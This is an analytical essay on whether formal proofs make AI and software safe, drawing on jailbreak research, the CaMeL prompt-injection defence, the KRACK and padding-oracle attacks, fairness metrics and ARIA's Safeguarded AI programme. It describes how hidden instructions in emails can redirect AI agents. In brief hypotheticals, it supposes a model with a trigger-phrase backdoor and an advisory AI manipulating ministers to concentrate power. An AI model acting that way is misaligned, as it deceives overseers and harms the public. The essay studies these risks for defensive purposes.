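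Language models have made attacks on AI a practical concern. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Carlini and Tramèr, explain why the old definition doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. An attacker can type anything, so there is no natural limit like ε, and nobody has a formal definition of harmful text. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but attackers may be able to fool the judge too. Rando and colleagues therefore see little hope of building defences on principled foundations.

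They still recommend narrow, well-defined formal problems for scientific progress, because a field that can't solve those has little chance with vaguer ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives similar advice. Researchers who have spent years on such problems, and know their faults, would like to have some of them back, because without them they can't tell whether a new defence works. When someone asked about text, Carlini said that a new defence for images takes two days to check, but that probably nobody knows how to check one for a language model.

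One certificate has carried over to language models. A defence called SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) calls SmoothLLM's guarantee the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. If the changes have an independent 80% chance of stopping an attack in each copy, a majority of 11 copies will resist it about 98.8% of the time.

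The original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces "always" with a probability. Both versions suit attacks that rely on a string of gibberish, which a few typos can ruin, but a request that works by flattery or a sad story still makes sense with typos. The same paper notes, as a distinct threat, that psychological manipulation over several turns of conversation can raise an attack's success rate by up to 32 percentage points.

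Developers of language models have taken mostly practical methods from the older research. They train models on known attacks, a method that researchers first developed for images. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still recommends doing more of this, while acknowledging that modern language models can be tricked into complying with arbitrary harmful requests. Another practice from the older research is to test a defence with attacks designed specifically to break it.

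Some of the same researchers have since sought guarantees from the software around the model rather than from the model itself. Carlini and Tramèr helped develop CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. Another reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. An ordinary program records where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before the agent does anything. If an attacker uses an email to try to change where the agent sends a file, the program stops the agent from sending it, even if the hidden instruction fooled the model.

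CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard test, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the resulting loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. The guarantee has a familiar limit, because it covers only where data can go and what the agent can do with it. The system breaks no rule if hidden text leads the model to write a false summary and send it to the right person.

This is encouraging for Guaranteed Safe AI, which also leaves the model alone and checks its output. But Carlini warned alignment researchers not to choose a problem that has adversarial examples as a subproblem. A verifier for a self-driving car can prove a route safe only if it has the pedestrian's location, which comes from a neural network that processes camera images.

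### Proofs about secret messages

In cryptography, a proof of security begins by defining what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. It then usually shows that anyone who could succeed could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring very large numbers.

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) examined several provable-security results. In some cases the formal conclusion agreed with common sense, but in others a simple informal argument was enough to reject it. They thought the mathematicians' habit of stating and proving theorems often had limited relevance to cryptography and led to confusing and misleading papers.

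One problem is that a valid theorem may guarantee very little. Take a hypothetical case in which the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps to solve, and the proof gives a way to turn any attack into a solution that takes 2⁴⁰ times as many steps as the attack. The theorem then rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second can complete 2⁴⁰ steps in about 18 minutes, so a user who reads only the words "provably secure" would be badly misled.

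A definition can also leave out something that attackers see. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) includes padding in SSL/TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, among its examples of inadequate definitions. Many ciphers work on blocks of a fixed size, so the sender pads a short message to fill the last block. In 2002 the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay showed that a server could reveal a message's contents by reporting whether its padding was correct. An attacker who repeatedly alters the encrypted message, sends it, and watches for the error can recover the text without solving the hard problem in the theorem. Each byte takes at most about 256 tries, or roughly 4,000 for a block of 16 bytes, while guessing the whole block could take 2¹²⁸.

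The critique annoyed many cryptographers. One, who had written dozens of articles and a two-volume book in the tradition under attack, compared the critique to postmodern criticism of culture and defended rigorous analysis as a central theme of the modern field. There is a good argument for their side, which is that people can see that a written definition omits error messages and add them, but can't correct a general feeling that a cipher is strong in the same way. Cryptographers later developed definitions that cover attackers who submit altered messages and observe the response.

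### The handshake

Wi-Fi is a well-known example of a product that was insecure even though its design had been proved secure. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* notes that researchers had proved the design of this handshake secure and that nobody had found a weakness in it in 14 years. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke it with an attack they called KRACK.

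When the phone receives the third message, it installs the key and sets a packet counter to its starting value. It then sends the fourth message as a confirmation. If the confirmation gets lost, the access point sends the third message again, as it should. An attacker can block the confirmation so that the third message arrives again, which makes the phone reinstall the same key and reset the counter.

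The reset matters because Wi-Fi encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the counter. If both repeat, the stream repeats. For example, if the phone uses the stream 0110 for two messages, 1010 and 0011, adding the bits without carrying gives the encrypted messages 1100 and 0101. An attacker who adds those the same way gets 1001, which is also the sum of the original messages, because the stream cancels out. If the attacker can guess that the first message was 1010, perhaps because it is a standard greeting, they can work out that the second was 0011.

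In a *key reinstallation attack*, the attacker never learns the key. According to slides for a talk on these attacks, researchers had proved the handshake and the encryption secure separately, but not in combination. The proofs also didn't model messages that arrive twice. As with the bugs in verified distributed systems, the problem was at the boundary of what people had verified.

The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi was missed partly because of how engineers write Wi-Fi standards. They worked in closed meetings, and outside researchers had trouble getting the documents.

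Research on Wi-Fi continued after the proof, and Vanhoef found the attack by studying the protocol after others had declared it secure. Three years later, Cas Cremers and colleagues presented *Countering the Kracks Caused by Cracking the Counters*, a formal analysis that includes repeated messages and the encryption that follows the handshake. Their model is detailed enough to reveal the KRACK attacks, and they used it to prove that the repaired protocol resists them.

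TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects most web traffic, shows what happens when the proofs come earlier. Researchers had mostly analysed previous versions after they were already in use. For this one, the standards body published drafts and invited analysis before settling the design in 2018. *Automated Analysis and Verification of TLS 1.3*, published in 2016 by Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, examined the tenth draft using a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that there are none within its model. The draft passed, but when the researchers added to the analysis a planned feature that would let a server ask a client to identify itself later in a connection, the program found a way for an attacker to impersonate a client. The working group confirmed the problem while it could still change the design.

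The proofs for TLS 1.3 had gaps too. In 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described Selfie, an attack that applies when two computers share a secret key in advance and each can act as client or server. An attacker sends one computer's messages back to it, and the computer mistakes them for its partner's. Earlier proofs had not covered a computer that uses the same key in both roles. This gap is much narrower than the one in Wi-Fi, and engineers can close it by giving each role its own key.

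### Fairness as an equation

Courts in parts of the United States use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined one such tool, COMPAS, in a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had marked Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were fair because defendants with a high score reoffended about equally often whatever their race.

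Both descriptions can be true. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used a simple identity to show why. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and t the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The share of harmless people whom the tool wrongly flags is then

p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v · t.

Suppose a tool for predicting who will reoffend is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, it flags 75% of those who reoffend, and 75% of those it flags reoffend. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 375 of them and 125 others, so it wrongly flags 25% of the 500 who don't reoffend. In the second group, 200 people reoffend. The tool flags 150 of them and 50 others, so it wrongly flags about 6% of the 800 who don't. When the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes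 mistakes, these three percentages can't all be the same for both groups.

In 2018 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave a tutorial on 21 competing definitions of fairness. A year later, Selbst, Boyd and colleagues warned of five traps in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. One of them, the formalism trap, is expecting a mathematical definition to capture everything that fairness means, when fairness also depends on procedure and context, and people can legitimately dispute it.

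A table of outcomes can't show whether the procedure behind them was fair. If an employer rejects one applicant for missing a deadline and another for being Black, the two rejections look identical in the table. Such a table also can't show whether a court should jail people based on a prediction at all.

Defenders of formal work can accept all of this. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) argues that formal methods force people to state what they are trying to achieve, and can show where a technical fix is bound to fail. The COMPAS dispute is a good example. Before the theorem, an official might reasonably have told the company to remove the bias. Afterwards it was clear that somebody had to decide which kind of error was worse, and that the company's engineers shouldn't be the ones to decide.

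### Why some fields corrected themselves

A proof can miss a threat that its field has not neglected. The Wi-Fi proofs missed repeated messages, but cryptographers already knew that reusing a counter is disastrous, and their encryption proof assumed it would not happen. They had failed to check whether the handshake prevented such reuse. The failure is a reason to want more complete proofs and people who attack finished products, but it gives little evidence that the field misplaced its effort.

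Research on adversarial examples comes closer to what critics of provable safety fear. Researchers wrote thousands of papers on a target that its own inventors considered a toy, and measurable progress earned them publications, much as higher test scores earned teachers a bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example. Research on spam filters and malware still continued, with few connections to the newer work. Nobody knows whether these researchers would otherwise have studied real attacks or some unrelated topic in machine learning. The pixel limit attracted them mainly because they could measure it. Most of the defences that Carlini broke came with a score and no proof, so a field can drift in this way even when its researchers aren't seeking guarantees.

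Fairness researchers did a great deal of work on the definitions, but criticism soon came from within the field. The paper on the formalism trap appeared at the field's own conference, where lawyers and sociologists also presented. Two of its authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had earlier co-written a paper on certifying that an algorithm has no disparate impact.

Cryptographers can recognize failures most easily, because a successful attack is hard to dispute. Vanhoef could decrypt a phone's traffic in front of an audience. Researchers who break a system also earn as much respect as those who design one. The altered digits Tramèr and colleagues produced were almost as clear, but few companies relied on certified image classifiers, so no customers demanded a better definition. Gilmer and colleagues had published their criticism two years earlier, but researchers kept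 publishing papers that used the existing definition.

It also matters whether anyone can repair the definition. Adding repeated messages to a model of Wi-Fi took skill, but everyone agreed on what to add. Nobody can add human perception to a limit on pixels, or justice to a table of error rates. In those cases, people have to recognize the definition's limits and change the question. CaMeL's developers did this when they stopped trying to make the language model itself resist every hidden instruction.

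By these standards, provable safety should correct itself fairly well when its products face attackers who can show that they got in, as the Red Team tried to do with the quadcopter. It is less likely to correct itself where failures are slow or open to dispute. If a company certified that its AI system doesn't manipulate voters, no single demonstration could settle whether it does, and a flawed definition of manipulation might go uncorrected for years.

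All of this evidence comes from famous cases, and they are famous mostly because something went wrong. KRACK made headlines, but protocols that work as proved attract no attention. Wi-Fi's first encryption system, WEP, had no comparable proof, and researchers broke it within about four years of its introduction. The handshake that KRACK attacked did have a proof, and it lasted 14 years. One pair of protocols can't show that proofs make systems last longer, but counting only the proofs that failed leaves out comparisons like this one. A fairer test would list fields when they adopted a formal definition and follow all of them, including those that quietly solved their problem. It would also include fields that never found a definition and achieved nothing.

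## Where have money and expert priorities gone?

Provable AI safety could drift as older fields did. The best evidence on whether it has comes from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British agency where Dalrymple worked. Dalrymple launched it to build the kind of system that "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" describes. ARIA has since changed the programme's plans twice and explained why.

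### The plan of 2024

ARIA published its first thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme in February 2024, according to *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024). It wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper that checks its outputs. That August, t3n's German news article *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* reported that Yoshua Bengio had joined as scientific director and noted that gatekeepers were still purely hypothetical.

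The programme's main link to the largest risks was the hoped-for international agreement that powerful AI must go through a gatekeeper. That rule would apply even to systems ARIA did not know about, whereas a proof that an AI system runs a power grid safely protects only the people who depend on that grid.

ARIA divided the work into three strands. Mathematicians and engineers would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. One non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use those tools. Other teams would apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the nine application teams. One wanted guarantees for AI that manages business processes, and the other for AI that coordinates millions of electric cars,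 heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Grid operators had not adopted this technique because it lacked safety guarantees.

### Two cancellations

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications for the £18 million closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway, and Dalrymple thought the selection would probably have ended with no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and its chief executive agreed.

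Later, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment such as a power grid. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis of May 2026, Ammann explained that the £18 million had moved to the tools and that applications would begin with cybersecurity. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. By December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, according to its current funding page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. The teams it funds work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team of attackers tests each system they verify.

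### Danger or ease?

ARIA says it turned to cybersecurity because of the danger there. *Safeguarded AI*, an earlier version of its programme page, describes cybersecurity as the area where the need for guarantees is most acute and urgent. Dalrymple pointed out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires but now send data over the internet, while AI is giving more people the ability to attack them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect these connections.

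Outside experts share the concern. In a survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, specialists ranked AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws as by far the biggest cybersecurity risk from AI. They also expected basic security failures to be the main cause of problems such as loss of control over AI and the theft of model weights. But a ranking of cybersecurity risks isn't evidence that these risks are larger than manipulation or the concentration of power.

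ARIA gave another reason for dropping the cyber-physical round. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface, assuming that companies might not make the most dangerous models openly available. In 2026 it concluded that this assumption was false. If companies release such models, a gatekeeper on a power grid does not restrain those models, and it makes sense to protect the systems that people might use them to attack.

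The documents also support the view that ARIA chose work because it was easier. Dalrymple said that feedback is much faster in information technology. Ammann's criteria for choosing an application are that it could eventually bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year and that it reveals or extends what AI-enabled formal methods can do. Neither criterion measures how far a project reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. The funding call that closed in July 2026 was for "the most ambitious, security-critical systems we can verify today". A funder whose priority was reducing the danger would first ask which systems would do the most damage if attackers broke in, and only then ask whether a proof would help.

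Familiarity may also have contributed. When Dalrymple cited the HACMS program as evidence that verification can make software secure, Kathleen Fisher, who had led the program, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

The timing doesn't show whether ARIA chose cybersecurity because it had become more urgent or because it had become easier to work on, since the same AI progress made both attacks and proofs easier. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026), a personal account by a computer scientist at Imperial College London, dates a sharp improvement in AI's ability to write formal proofs to late 2025, when ARIA made its first cancellation.

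Fast feedback can also be a good reason to choose a project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verified grid controller would prevent three times as much harm as a verified firewall. Count the firewall's benefit as 1 and the controller's as 3. If the controller has a 20% chance of being ready before serious attacks begin and the firewall has an 80% chance, the firewall is the better choice, with an expected benefit of 0.8 compared with 0.6. If the attacks are ten years away, the chances might be 70% and 95%, and the controller is the better choice, with 2.1 compared with 0.95. Dalrymple had come to expect AI to change society sooner, and on that forecast it was sensible to prefer quick results.

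The strongest evidence for the streetlight worry is that ARIA kept the proofs and dropped the attempt to build international agreement, a political task that nobody can write as a specification. Its goal narrowed from all powerful AI to particular pieces of software. This happened through a series of reasonable steps, similar to those that led the imaginary team to prove only that a filter checks a list.

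A defender could reply that a research agency was never likely to secure an agreement among governments, and that ARIA openly admitted when its chances got worse. ARIA also moved the £18 million from one part of a provable-safety programme to another, rather than taking it from work on judgment-heavy risks. The programme still includes a strand for economists, lawyers and political scientists.

The danger explains fairly well why ARIA chose computer security, but not why it chose proof. Better passwords or faster repairs might protect a water company more cheaply, but the programme exists to extend formal methods, so that comparison is outside its scope. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, which would answer much of the streetlight worry. But there is little time left, because the programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether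 there will be another call for applications that year.

### How much money is £59 million?

Safeguarded AI runs for about three and a half years and spends an average of roughly £17 million a year. The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, had £27 million available and had chosen 60 research projects in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a February 2026 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the foundation Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million on 21 areas of AI safety, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. These budgets cover different periods, but each is smaller than Safeguarded AI's total budget.

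Provable safety is therefore more than a tiny niche among publicly visible programs. Its share of all AI safety work is harder to estimate because the budgets of AI companies' own safety teams are mostly private.

More money for proof is coming. In *High Voltage*, Galois describes a project, conceived and funded by the research organisation RAND, to show that AI can help verify critical infrastructure software at commercial scale. Galois expects AI to reduce the work from person-years to person-days. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a RAND study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. Daigle's *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (2026) reports that DARPA has also started a program that combines machine learning with automated reasoning.

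Safeguarded AI's £59 million budget doesn't prove that money was diverted from larger risks. ARIA exists to fund potentially transformative research, and without Safeguarded AI it might have spent the money on another branch of science. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, so it doesn't treat proof as the only AI safety work worth supporting.

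The loss to other AI safety research depends on how likely that research was to get the money. If the chance was one in ten, the expected loss is £5.9 million, slightly more than the £5.6 million that OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project. If it was one in two, the loss is £29.5 million, more than the project's whole fund. We can't tell from ARIA's accounts which is closer, but the lower chance seems more plausible because the agency's remit is so broad.

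The calculation is different for a philanthropist who has already set money aside for AI safety, because every pound spent on proof leaves a pound less for other AI risks. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* urges philanthropists to maximise the number of formal-methods experts who can protect computer systems, and the number of critical systems each can secure. If donors pay for this out of an AI safety budget, they divert money from other AI safety projects, but this is harmful only if those projects would have done more good.

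ARIA's spending could also speed up AI development. The agency plans to release its tools as open source, and Dalrymple expects leading AI companies to use them as training tasks. Models that got better at formal reasoning would make the tools more valuable, but the models might also become more capable in other ways, which wouldn't necessarily make them safer.

### What the researchers would have done instead

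Most of the people ARIA funded for applications were already working on something close to their project. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, who lead Oxford's business-process project, planned to use PRISM, an established verification toolset. Thomas Morstyn, who leads the grid project, is a professor of power systems. A third team, led by the heads of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. It seems unlikely that any of them would have studied deceptive AI without ARIA's funding, which probably brought them closer to AI safety.

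The people who run the programme had more options. Ammann has spent nearly a decade working to make advanced AI go well and founded an organisation that brings AI researchers, neuroscientists and physicists together to study intelligence. Someone with that background could have led work on a different AI risk. A few such generalists may matter more than dozens of verification engineers, because people who can lead research on a poorly defined problem are scarce.

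Donaldson's career shows how hard it is to say what a specialist would otherwise do. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015, as a student, a postdoctoral researcher and then a lecturer at Imperial. A fellow doctoral student warned that "nobody is ever going to use this stuff". Around 2014 Donaldson began to experiment with fuzzing, which found real bugs in programs with millions of lines of code, and developers fixed them. Google bought the company Donaldson founded to test graphics software.

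AI then drew Donaldson back. Donaldson had no experience with Lean but proved a sizeable theorem in it with a model's help. Donaldson now works on Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build formally verified software, especially the software that runs language models for their users. Without AI and ARIA, Donaldson would probably still be testing graphics compilers, so this looks like a gain for AI safety rather than a diversion.

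The same history also suggests that some specialists can switch fields. Donaldson moved twice, each time toward the method that was getting results, and so might also have agreed to test AI models for dangerous behaviour if someone had funded the work. But both moves were small, since both fields aim to make software correct and Donaldson never entirely left formal methods.

Students are easier to redirect. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes an "FM MATS", named after an existing fellowship for new AI safety researchers, to train many people quickly in AI safety through formal methods. It would recruit partly from people who want to work on AI safety but haven't decided how, some of whom would otherwise study manipulation or deception. The case that provable safety diverts effort is stronger for this program than for any project on ARIA's list.

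### Do experts consider proof easy?

If the streetlight worry is right, we would expect experts to consider proof easier than other safety work but less important. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists about both ease and importance, in what they describe as the first survey to rank a comprehensive set of technical research areas. Earlier overviews, such as the 2025 Singapore Consensus on research priorities, described the areas without ranking them.

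O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to take a survey and got answers from 53, between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the research areas they knew from a list of 105 and rated how far they agreed with two statements about each, from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings for the two statements to rank the 76 areas with enough answers.

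| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank of 76 | People who rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 | 9 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 | 4 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 | 12 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 | 11 |
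| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 65 | 4 |
| Limits of transformers | 2.33 | 3.67 | 70 | 3 |

Formal verification doesn't fit the prediction, because the specialists thought it fairly important but not very tractable. They thought work on deception, which nobody can specify, was both important and tractable. Research on the limits of transformers, the design behind today's language models, seems to fit best, since they considered it tractable but unimportant. Robustness to small changes, which had attracted thousands of papers, came near the bottom of their ratings.

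The numbers are rough. The specialists disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area, with a variance of 2.63 for importance. With 12 ratings, the average of 3.92 has a margin of error of about one point either way. Other areas had only three or four ratings. The survey also predates the jump in AI's ability to write proofs, and it covered verifying AI systems, not the ordinary software that ARIA now concentrates on. Specialists might rate that work as more tractable today.

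A bigger limitation is that the survey can't compare work on proof with work on some of the risks critics care about most. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance. They included methods for preventing AI from concentrating power, but too few respondents rated them to produce a ranking. Half of those who described their background worked in academia, and 84% were specialists in machine learning or computing. The survey itself shows the streetlight effect, because it ranks only the areas for which the researchers could find enough experts.

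In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question about AI security. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of possible projects at a workshop. One project was to prove that an AI system can't perform specific actions, such as copying itself out of a company's computers. It ranked tenth of 68 for importance, or ninth after the researchers merged two similar projects above it.

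A single lower rating could have changed that position. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a top rating counts ten times as much as the next one. The project's average was 35.2, which ten people could produce with three 5s, five 4s and two 3s. If one of them had chosen a 4 instead of a 5, the average would have fallen to 26.2. Even with all 14 people voting, one such change would have lowered it to about 28.8, below the 33.1 of the project in eleventh place.

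The project did much worse on cost-effectiveness, which Gekker and colleagues calculated as

importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

It scored 0.03, tying for 17th among the 20 projects with listed scores. All 20 did well on at least one of the two measures, so this is not a ranking of all 68 projects. The top-scoring project, a public collection of security guides and training materials, scored 2.29, although its importance rating was only 8.75.

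The formula's denominator combines difficulty and crowding. It must be between 1,000 and 1,400 for the proof project, compared with about 4 for the collection of guides. The proof project's figure could be high because the work needs enormous effort or because many people are already doing it. If crowding accounts for much of the difference, that would suggest that effort has concentrated on proof.

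Some of the researchers could profit from the agenda. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. According to the disclosure statement, formal verification of security properties is closely aligned with its products. Three others work for Irregular, an AI security testing company that helped design the method. RAND sent the agenda to independent reviewers and told them about these interests. Because the scores came from the workshop and the effort interviews, the conflicts raise more concern about the choice of method and the written recommendations than about any single score.

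Both studies suggest that experts see proof as useful but resource-intensive. That counts against the simple version of the streetlight worry, that researchers choose proof because it is easy. A subtler version survives, since a hard problem can still attract people because everyone can recognise a solution. Donaldson's experience weakens that version a little. People who use a proof assistant never know how close they are to finishing, because a small flaw in a definition can force them to redo much of the work. Adding one feature to the verified seL4 kernel took about a person-year of new proof work. A researcher who wanted steady publishable results might do better to run tests.

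### Is the rest of AI safety any better?

The fourth premise of the worry, that effort would otherwise have gone to the decisive risks, looks doubtful if most alignment research already goes to easier problems, as John Wentworth claims in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He argues that this could happen because people who attack the hard problems tend to get stuck, while people who find something more manageable have results to show and so attract funding and newcomers.

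The expert survey gives this charge some support. Nine of the fifteen areas rated most promising involved evaluating, detecting or monitoring harmful behaviour. The specialists also agreed most about areas of this kind, which O'Brien and colleagues say tend to have well-defined objectives and a clear path to results. Wentworth would expect the field to favour such areas. But the charge assumes we already know which work is most useful. These areas might also be the best ones to work on, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

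Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing, the main alternative to proof, is also limited, because it covers only what testers think to try. *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026), a draft paper on computer security, notes that tests of ordinary software can likewise cover only a tiny fraction of the ways a real system might run. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years.

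Random testing avoids the need to think of every case, but it gives weak guarantees about rare failures. If a system fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so a million tests without a failure justify 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A service answering a billion questions a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers deliberately look for unusual inputs.

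A specialist in the survey made a similar point about AI models. Evaluators may be able to detect dangerous abilities they already suspect, but unexpected ones are much harder to find. A model could behave badly only when it sees a certain phrase, and testers who never think to try that phrase would miss the behavior.

But testing has an advantage over proof, because testers can recognise harm without defining it. Someone who reads a conversation in which a chatbot isolates a lonely user from friends can see that something is wrong, although nobody has a formal specification of manipulation. Tests can reveal any harm that people recognise, but only in the situations testers try.

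Moving money from proof to testing would therefore help with some of the risks that proof can't address, but others would still go undetected. Suppose an AI system advises a government well for years, then uses a crisis to steer ministers toward a decision that gives its developer lasting power. Nobody could have written a specification that ruled this out, and to catch it, testers would have had to imagine the crisis in advance.

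## Does proof free people for questions that need judgment?

Defenders of provable safety expect proof to free people for the questions that need judgment. A reviewer of an ordinary program has to check every line, because any of them could contain a fault. Once a computer has checked a proof that the program meets its specification, the reviewer doesn't have to search the program for violations of that specification or read the proof. Users of the seL4 kernel, for example, can ignore all 480,000 lines of its proof. They can spend their time deciding what the specification should require and how far to trust the proof's assumptions about the world.

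AI makes this argument stronger. Ammann notes that AI agents can now produce more in an hour than a human team once produced in months. People who tried to read all of it would read it badly and have no time for anything else. If AI also supplies proofs, Ammann expects that people will mainly have to trust "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which a small team could audit while many more AI agents did the rest. On this view, someone who worries mainly about manipulation or the concentration of power should welcome proofs that are easy to produce, because without them the people who could work on those risks will be busy checking code.

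The argument could succeed even if Dickson is right that the gravest risks resist specification. But it combines three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Proof saves reviewers' time.
2. Writing a specification exposes disagreements and hidden assumptions.
3. People spend the time they save on harder questions.

### What reviewers no longer have to read

A proof saves reading time only if the specification is short and easy enough to review faster than the program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer can carefully review 200 lines of code an hour, so a 10,000-line program takes 50 hours. Specifications are denser, so suppose the engineer can review only 20 lines an hour. A 500-line specification then takes 25 hours, half as long as the program, but a 2,000-line specification takes 100 hours, twice as long as the program.

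Amazon's cloud business has one of the longest public records of using such methods in industry. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes how the company's engineers adopted TLA+, a mathematical language for describing a system's design. An engineer writes down the design, everything that might happen to the system (such as lost messages and failed disks) and the rules it must obey. A program called a model checker then checks every sequence of events in a limited version of the system and reports any that breaks a rule. The engineers wanted to capture the essence of a design in a few hundred lines, far fewer than the code contains.

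By 2015, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. The TLA+ model checker found a flaw in the database DynamoDB that could lose customers' data. Triggering the flaw took at least 35 steps, and extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed it. The engineer who did the TLA+ work had also written informal proofs by hand, and thought TLA+ was more reliable and took less time.

Another engineer started with an algorithm that had a bug several reviews had missed and that surfaced only after months of testing. The engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and describing the algorithm, and the model checker then found the bug in seconds. It also showed that the team's already reviewed fix didn't work.

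These cases are good evidence that a computer can catch design errors that careful reviewers miss, but weaker evidence that it saves reviewers time. Newcombe and colleagues were describing their own successes, and they didn't compare the hours that teams spent on review before and after adopting model checking. The model checker also covered only the design, and they said they didn't know whether the code matched it.

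By 2023, Amazon had used TLA+ for more than ten years on dozens of projects, according to slides by Schwiderski-Grosche (2023). Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes a tool that compares the logs of running systems with their formal specifications, which partly checks that the code matches the design. Engineers can also use one specification to check a design, monitor the finished system and simulate how it behaves under load, so time spent reviewing that specification helps with all three tasks.

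Newcombe and colleagues reported that engineers at every level got useful results from TLA+ within two or three weeks. But Brooker and Desai report that many engineers struggled when Amazon tried to spread it beyond the first teams, and the company turned to P, an existing language closer to ordinary programming. The first teams probably included the people who found TLA+ easiest.

Byron Cook of Amazon explained on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that engineers also have to keep repairing proofs, because cloud software changes constantly. Even renaming a variable can make an automatic proof search that took three seconds take 400, or never finish. Cook expects AI to take over much of this work.

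A controlled experiment measured time directly, although the participants were writing proofs, not reviewing them. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to translate six mathematical problems and their ordinary written proofs into Lean. Each person did three problems in a week when they could use any AI tools and three in a week when they could use none, with the order of the weeks randomised.

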